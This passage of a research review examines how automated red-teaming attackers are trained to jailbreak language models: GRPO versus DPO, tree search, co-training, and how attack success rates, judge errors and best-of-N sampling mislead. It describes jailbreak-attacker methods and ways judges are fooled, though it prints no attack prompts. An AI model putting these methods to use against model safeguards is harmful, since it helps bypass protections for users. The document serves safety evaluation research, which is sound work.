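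Training against learned attackers protected OpenAI's targets better than training against fixed ones, even when the fixed attackers could use the tool. But Wallace and colleagues did not compare GPT-Red with an attacker trained by DPO or imitation. A DPO attacker could also start from a frontier model, face many targets and test its drafts, so GPT-Red's success doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better algorithm.

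### A direct test against a DPO attacker

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy et al., 2025) compares DialTree, an attacker trained with GRPO, with MTSA, the multi-turn attacker trained with DPO. Both had one attempt at each of 200 HarmBench goals. Against six commercial models, DialTree succeeded 82.7% of the time on average and MTSA 25.1%. Against six open models, the figures were 80.2% and 37.9%.

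This is a large gap, but the attackers differ in more than the algorithm. DialTree first imitates 397 example conversations, then explores a tree of possible conversations during training. At each turn, it writes four messages for every open conversation, sends them to the target, and drops conversations that break the required format or go off topic. It keeps up to 32 conversations and continues for up to five turns. At test time, it writes a single conversation without searching.

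In a smaller version of the experiment, DialTree's success rate averaged about 76% on three open models. Removing the tree lowered it to about 66%, and keeping the tree but not pruning any bad conversations lowered it to about 51%. MTSA averaged 46% on the same models, so the tree explains only part of DialTree's lead. The rest could come from GRPO, the pruning, the base model or the training goals.

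GRPO also needed a fix before it worked. During training, DialTree's attacker began to lose the format it had learned by imitation. Within 40 steps, almost all of its conversations contained a malformed message, and its reward collapsed. This probably happened because most early attacks failed, and lowering their probability also lowered the probability of the formatting they shared with good attacks. Likelihood displacement in DPO has a similar cause. The researchers fixed the formatting problem by leaving the formatting out of the update whenever an attack had a negative advantage.

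The comparison with imitation is cleaner because the starting point was the same. The reinforcement learning stage improved on the imitation-only attacker against all 12 models. After this stage, the attacker used some strategies, such as switching between languages, that did not appear in the examples it had imitated.

An attacker can also learn from past attempts without changing its weights. AutoDAN-Turbo, which keeps a library of strategies and retrieves those that worked before, averaged 33.8% on the commercial models and 33.3% on the open ones in the same tests. Its average was higher than the DPO attacker's on the commercial models but lower on the open ones.

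### What happens without co-training

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train an attacker, a target and a judge in turn. The attacker's reward includes a penalty for attacks that resemble its earlier successful ones. Over 16 rounds, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against Nemotron-Nano-8B, a weaker target. But the paper compares the attacker only with its starting point and simplified versions of itself, so the results don't show whether GRPO trains better attackers than DPO or imitation.

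The simplified versions are still informative. This table shows the attackers after four rounds, with variety measured from 0 to 1.

| Training | Variety | ASR on Nemotron-Nano-8B | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training and variety penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Co-training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Variety penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

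The attacker trained alone with no penalty had almost no variety left. It was the best of the four against the weak target and the worst against the stronger one. (The paper's text gives its success rate on Llama as 2.8%, not 0.2%, but even at 2.8% it would be no better than the others.) These results support OpenAI's observation that attackers trained alone become narrow, and here the data are available. Co-training preserved far more variety than the penalty did.

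All four versions used the same algorithm, so opponents and rewards can matter a great deal even when the loss stays the same. Comparing DPO with GRPO across papers that use different opponents and rewards is therefore unreliable.

### Choosing a method

The compute needed for training depends heavily on how many times the attacker has to run the target. DialTree's tree needs up to 340 target responses per goal, or at most 1.7 million over ten passes through 500 goals. This was feasible because the target had only a billion parameters. Diao and colleagues collected 375,000 responses over three rounds of DPO, and Zhu and Yang ran their agent only 33,540 times. These results show that DPO can produce a useful attacker from a fairly small batch, but we can't use them to compare how fast the algorithms learn because the experiments pursued different goals.

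DPO also makes it easier to reuse old data than GRPO does. A team can store its pairs, add attacks written by people or other models, and train again with different settings without querying the target. GRPO would need new attacks for each of those runs. DPO's advantage shrinks as the old pairs become outdated. Imitation is the most flexible of the three because it can train on any attack that still works, even without a failed attack to pair with it.

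The evidence on stability favours DPO less than AdvGame suggests. GRPO was unstable in that experiment and in DialTree before the repair, but it was stable in all of the Microsoft team's co-training runs. DPO can also fail; for example, Li and colleagues' attacker wrote gibberish after too many rounds.

Online training has a better chance of finding new attacks because it samples from the updated attacker more often. If a new strategy works once, the next batch can contain variations on it, whereas an attacker trained in long rounds may generate thousands of attacks before its next update. But frequent sampling does not guarantee variety, since both Microsoft's attacker and TriPlay-RL's simplest version produced a very narrow range of attacks when trained with GRPO.

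Some of the best tools for exploration would work with either method. DialTree's branches are alternative messages written at the same point in a conversation, so they could form preference pairs. GPT-Red's drafts could also be paired, with the attack that worked as the winner and an earlier failed version as the loser.

A small team whose target is slow or expensive to query has good reason to start with imitation and a few rounds of DPO. A laboratory that can run its target millions of times has more to gain from online training, using either GRPO or online DPO. Outside red teaming, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on maths and general instructions, which suggests that the choice between them may matter less than fresh data and a reliable judge.

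Researchers could settle the question for attackers by taking several copies of one imitation-trained attacker and training each further with a different method: more imitation, DPO in rounds, online DPO or GRPO. Each copy would need the same goals, judge and number of target responses, and the researchers would have to repeat every run with several random seeds. They could then test the attackers on frozen targets that none had trained against, and measure how many attacks succeeded and how varied the successful ones were.

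## What can the success rates show about the attacker and the target?

An attack success rate (ASR) can show that one attacker beats another on the same goals, against the same target and under the same judge. A low ASR doesn't show that the target is safe, because another attacker may succeed. Comparisons between attackers are also uncertain, because the number of attempts, luck, judge errors and the choice of training round can each shift the result by several percentage points, which is as much as some rounds of DPO add.

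### How the number of attempts shapes the curve

Suppose every attempt at every goal succeeds independently with the same probability. The best-of-25 score then depends on that probability as follows:

| Chance per attempt | Best-of-25 score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 15% | 98.3% |
| 30% | 99.99% |

A fairly weak attacker that fails on 85% of its attempts can still score 98%. If DPO doubled its chance per attempt from 15% to 30%, the score would rise by less than two points, and a graph of scores by round would show a plateau.

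Real goals differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than the table suggests. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained attacker against Llama-3-8B. It succeeded on 7.5% of goals with one attempt and 49% with 120. If all the goals had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on nearly all of them with 120 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances for different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β), and for large N

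best-of-N score ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that the attacker almost never succeeds on many of the goals, so the score climbs slowly. With α at 0.3 and β at 1.7, the average chance is still 15%, but the best-of-25 score is about 58% instead of 98%. It would take 1,000 attempts per goal to reach 86%.

With a best-of-25 score of 98%, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds could be as low as 14%, if all goals are equally hard, or as high as 98%, if the attacker always succeeds on most goals and never on the rest. The calculation is slightly more complicated for Li and colleagues' jailbreaks, because they rank the 25 prompts by the target's probabilities and keep only the top one. Selecting attempts with a separate score probably makes little difference, though. When Chouldechova and colleagues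 did this with another attack, the attack success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge picked the best attempt.

The number of attempts can change which attacker looks better. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was behind after one attempt was ahead after 15. The same could happen between rounds of DPO. Suppose an early attacker succeeds 10% of the time on every goal, while a later one succeeds 90% of the time on two thirds of the goals and never on the rest. The ASR per attempt rises from 10% to 60%, but the best-of-25 score falls from 93% to 67%.

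A best-of-k score should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same k. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each to Llama 2 7B 50 times with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for one response per request and 88% for its best jailbreak, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so an attacker can get credit for them without getting the target to break any rules.

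### How large does a gain have to be?

If an attacker succeeds on a share p of n test goals, the standard error of its attack success rate (ASR) is √(p(1 − p) / n). MTSA used 200 goals, so an ASR near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about seven points either way. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of goals has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gain of two or three points on one model is not clear evidence of improvement. The 13-point gain on Vicuna-7B over two rounds is 2.7 standard errors, which is clear evidence.

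Small tests give less precise success rates. Li and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful behaviours, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 90% to nearly 100%.

Pairing can reduce the uncertainty without adding goals. If both attackers try the same n goals, we can compare them using only the goals on which their results differ. Let b be the number of goals on which only the later attacker succeeds, and c the number on which only the earlier one does. The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n. The table shows three combinations of b and c that give a three-point gain on 200 goals.

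| Only the later attacker succeeds | Only the earlier attacker succeeds | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 4 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 44 | 4.8 points |

The gain is probably real in the first case, but it could easily be chance in the last. MTSA's totals don't show which case applies, so authors should publish the result for each goal.

Neither pairing nor testing on thousands of goals reduces the variation between training runs. A standard error calculated over goals applies to one trained attacker, but a claim about DPO covers all the attackers that the same procedure might have produced. If ASRs vary between training runs with a standard deviation of five points, this variation gives the difference between two methods a standard error of about seven points with one run each and about three with five runs each.

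*Which Loopholes Get Found?* handles this well in its maths experiments, which used three random seeds in each main setting and calculated intervals by resampling whole runs instead of individual answers. A model counted as exploiting a flaw in the judge only when the rate was at least five points above its starting value in two consecutive tests. Developers of an attacker model could use a similar rule to decide whether a fall in the attack success rate is a real reversal or the result of one unlucky test.

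### How often are the judges wrong?

Two error rates determine how a judge distorts the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured ASR = TPR · true ASR + FPR · (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge's errors can make two equally safe targets look different. In their example, both targets have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each target.

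The same can happen between rounds. Suppose the true ASR stays at 30% and the judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes, but the attacker learns to write prompts that raise the judge's false positive rate from 5% to 20%. The measured ASR then rises from 30.5% to 41%.

False positives also add up over repeated attempts. If a target never misbehaves but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses at random, the best-of-25 score will be about 40%.

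Published measurements of judge error differ widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judges with human labels, using responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set split equally between harmful and harmless responses, the judges averaged only slightly better than chance. When the attack was just the harmful request itself, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

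The paper also corrected ASRs by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of each request had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it.

These results make judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) as harmful, although the percentages printed beside the harmful and non-harmful counts are swapped.

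Two other checks were much more favourable. In *AgenticRed* (2026), five annotators reviewed 200 randomly chosen responses. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 91%, and it caught about 93% of real successes, a figure calculated from its other reported score. For DialTree, Guo and colleagues had three experts rate 132 responses from 30 conversations. Cohen's kappa between the experts and GPT-4o was 0.75, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

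The same classifier can evidently do well on one set of attacks and badly on another, so a team can't assume that an accuracy figure from someone else's paper applies to its own attacker.

### Why testing needs a different judge

If the same judge is used in training and testing, attacks that exploit its mistakes look like progress. Guo and colleagues therefore trained DialTree with a small safety classifier and tested it with GPT-4o. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* trained with a language-model judge and tested with detectors from garak, a security-testing tool. The trained attackers still did better than untrained ones, even on unfamiliar kinds of goals, which suggests they had learned more than how to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

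However, a second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often a judge was right about responses that all the other judges had misjudged. Three of its judges were right on only 17% to 30% of such responses. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, and people still need to label a sample.

Those labels can also correct the ASR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a sample that people and the judge have both assessed. Rearranging the formula above gives

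true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, correcting the measured ASR of 41% with the current false positive rate of 20% gives the true figure of 30%. If the team had labelled a sample only in the first round, it would use that round's false positive rate of 5% and get a "corrected" ASR of 42%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this kind of shared calibration and notes that even a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. Each round being compared needs its own labelled sample, and the intervals should reflect the size of that sample as well as the number of test goals.

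The simplest way to check a best-of-k score is to have people review the attempt that counted as a success for each goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

### The cost of picking the best round

Developers who keep the best attacker from a series of rounds will usually overstate its ASR, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose 15 rounds produce attackers that all have a true ASR of 60%, and the developers test each on a different set of 200 goals. The best score will be about 66% on average. With 50 goals per test, it will be about 72%.

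The bias from choosing the best round is smaller if every round uses the same goals, because the rounds' scores then tend to rise and fall together. Choosing by a more precise measure also reduces the bias. Li and colleagues chose among their 15 rounds by the target's log-probability for the goal text, which carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

Choosing the round on one set of goals and reporting the ASR on another removes the bias. The same applies to choosing a random seed or a value of beta. Publishing the scores for all rounds also helps, because readers can see whether the best round is part of a trend or an isolated spike.

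### Measuring variety

Two attackers with the same ASR can differ greatly in how many weaknesses they find. Researchers measure variety in three main ways:

| Measure | What it captures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | How different the prompts are in meaning | Differences in topic or length |
| Entropy | How widely the attacker spreads its probability | Random wording and garbled text |
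| Number of strategies | How many kinds of attack appear | A poor list of strategies, or very rare ones |

Average embedding distance can make a repetitive attacker look varied. Suppose an attacker has only three prompts and uses them equally often, and any two different prompts have a cosine similarity of zero. The average similarity between two random attacks is then 0.33. By this measure, the attacker is more varied than Diao and colleagues' attacker before DPO, whose average was 0.42.

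Entropy is computed from the attacker's own probabilities, so it needs no second model. It is good at detecting an attacker that writes almost the same text every time. But an attacker that adds random filler to a single strategy can still have high entropy. Some of Li and colleagues' later attackers seem to have done this.

Counting strategies is closest to what developers need, since each strategy may require a different fix. The count should come from a fixed number of attacks, because a larger sample will turn up more rare strategies. It should also reflect how often each strategy appears. If one strategy accounts for 94% of attacks and six others for 1% each, the simple count is seven, but the effective number, calculated as the exponential of the entropy across strategies, is 1.4.

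No single measure is enough to detect mode collapse, but a strategy count combined with embedding distance would catch most cases. Both should cover only successful attacks, because variety among failed attacks is of little use. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of its best trained attackers, a loss of variety that the ASR alone would not show.

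### What does a failed attacker prove about the target?

A target that resists a fixed set of prompts may still be easy to attack. Diao and colleagues' final Llama target, T3, gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of their fixed test prompts but to 74.0% of the final attacker's prompts. The table compares T3 with the public models they tested.

| Model under attack | Fixed test prompts | Final trained attacker |
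|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| T3 | 7.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 9.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 22.4% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 97.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests except for T3, which is the second safest on the fixed prompts but only the fourth safest against the trained attacker. This is probably because T3 had learned to resist attacks generated using example prompts from the same collection as the fixed prompts. The trained attacker had also adapted to T3's predecessors, which makes the second test harder for T3 than for the other models. A fixed test is most misleading for a target trained on similar prompts, as hardened targets usually are.

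Even 74.0% may be too low, because no attacker in the experiment ever trained against T3 itself.

Similarly, a target that resists a trained attacker can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The next table shows how well the targets in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* resisted several attacks after training with AdvGame. Unlike the other attacks, GCG uses the target's gradients and often produces unreadable prompts.

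| Target | PAIR | TAP | AdvGame's attacker, best-of-10 | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO | 7.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, IPO | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama, DPO | 9.1% | 12.8% | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama, IPO | 10.3% | 9.4% | 9.8% | 35.3% |

Training against readable attacks protected these targets well against other readable attacks. It also helped against GCG, which had succeeded 61.6% of the time on the original Qwen, but GCG remained at least twice as successful as AdvGame's own attacker. The 11.3% alone therefore makes the target look safer than it is. AdvGame is meant to defend only against readable attacks, and the paper suggests a separate filter for unreadable text.

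An attacker that fails may also still be able to improve. Hu and colleagues compared attackers that stayed frozen during an attack with copies that kept learning from each batch of attempts on a goal, giving both 120 attempts per goal. Across four targets, the frozen attackers succeeded on 55.9% of goals on average and the updated ones on 72.4%. An attacker that had already been through reinforcement learning also improved, with its success rate against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rising from 47.0% to 70.0%. A plateau in ordinary training therefore doesn't show that the model has reached its limit against that target.

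If an attacker fails in all 3,000 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 0.1%. This bound applies only to prompts from that attacker, for goals like those in the test, and it holds only if the judge rarely misses a success. At a rate of 0.1%, a million such attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes.

When the ASR levels off at a low value, the target may have become robust or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. Diao and colleagues' Qwen models ended at 1.1%, and we can't tell which happened from that number alone. Attacking the final Qwen target with the stronger Llama attacker would help. A better test would be to freeze the target, train several new attackers against it from different starting points and with different methods, and report the most successful one. If they all fail, the target is probably hard to attack with that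 amount of effort, but that doesn't show that it is safe.

### What an evaluator should report

At a minimum, a paper on an attacker trained in rounds should give:

- the ASR for every round, including the attacker before DPO, and the rule for choosing the final round
- the number of attempts per goal, with both the single-attempt ASR and the best-of-k score, and a baseline that repeats the plain request k times
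- the number of test goals, how they differ from the training goals, and the result on each one
- the judges used in training and in testing, with error rates from human labels for each target and each round compared
- results on frozen targets that played no part in training, including some from other model families
- the variety of the successful attacks, by at least two measures
- the number of complete training runs and the spread of results between them.

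If the target was trained too, the paper should also test each round's attacker against each round's target, and test the final target with attacks from outside the experiment. Apart from repeating the training, these checks take little extra compute. A team that can do only one training run should say so and treat small gains as unproven.
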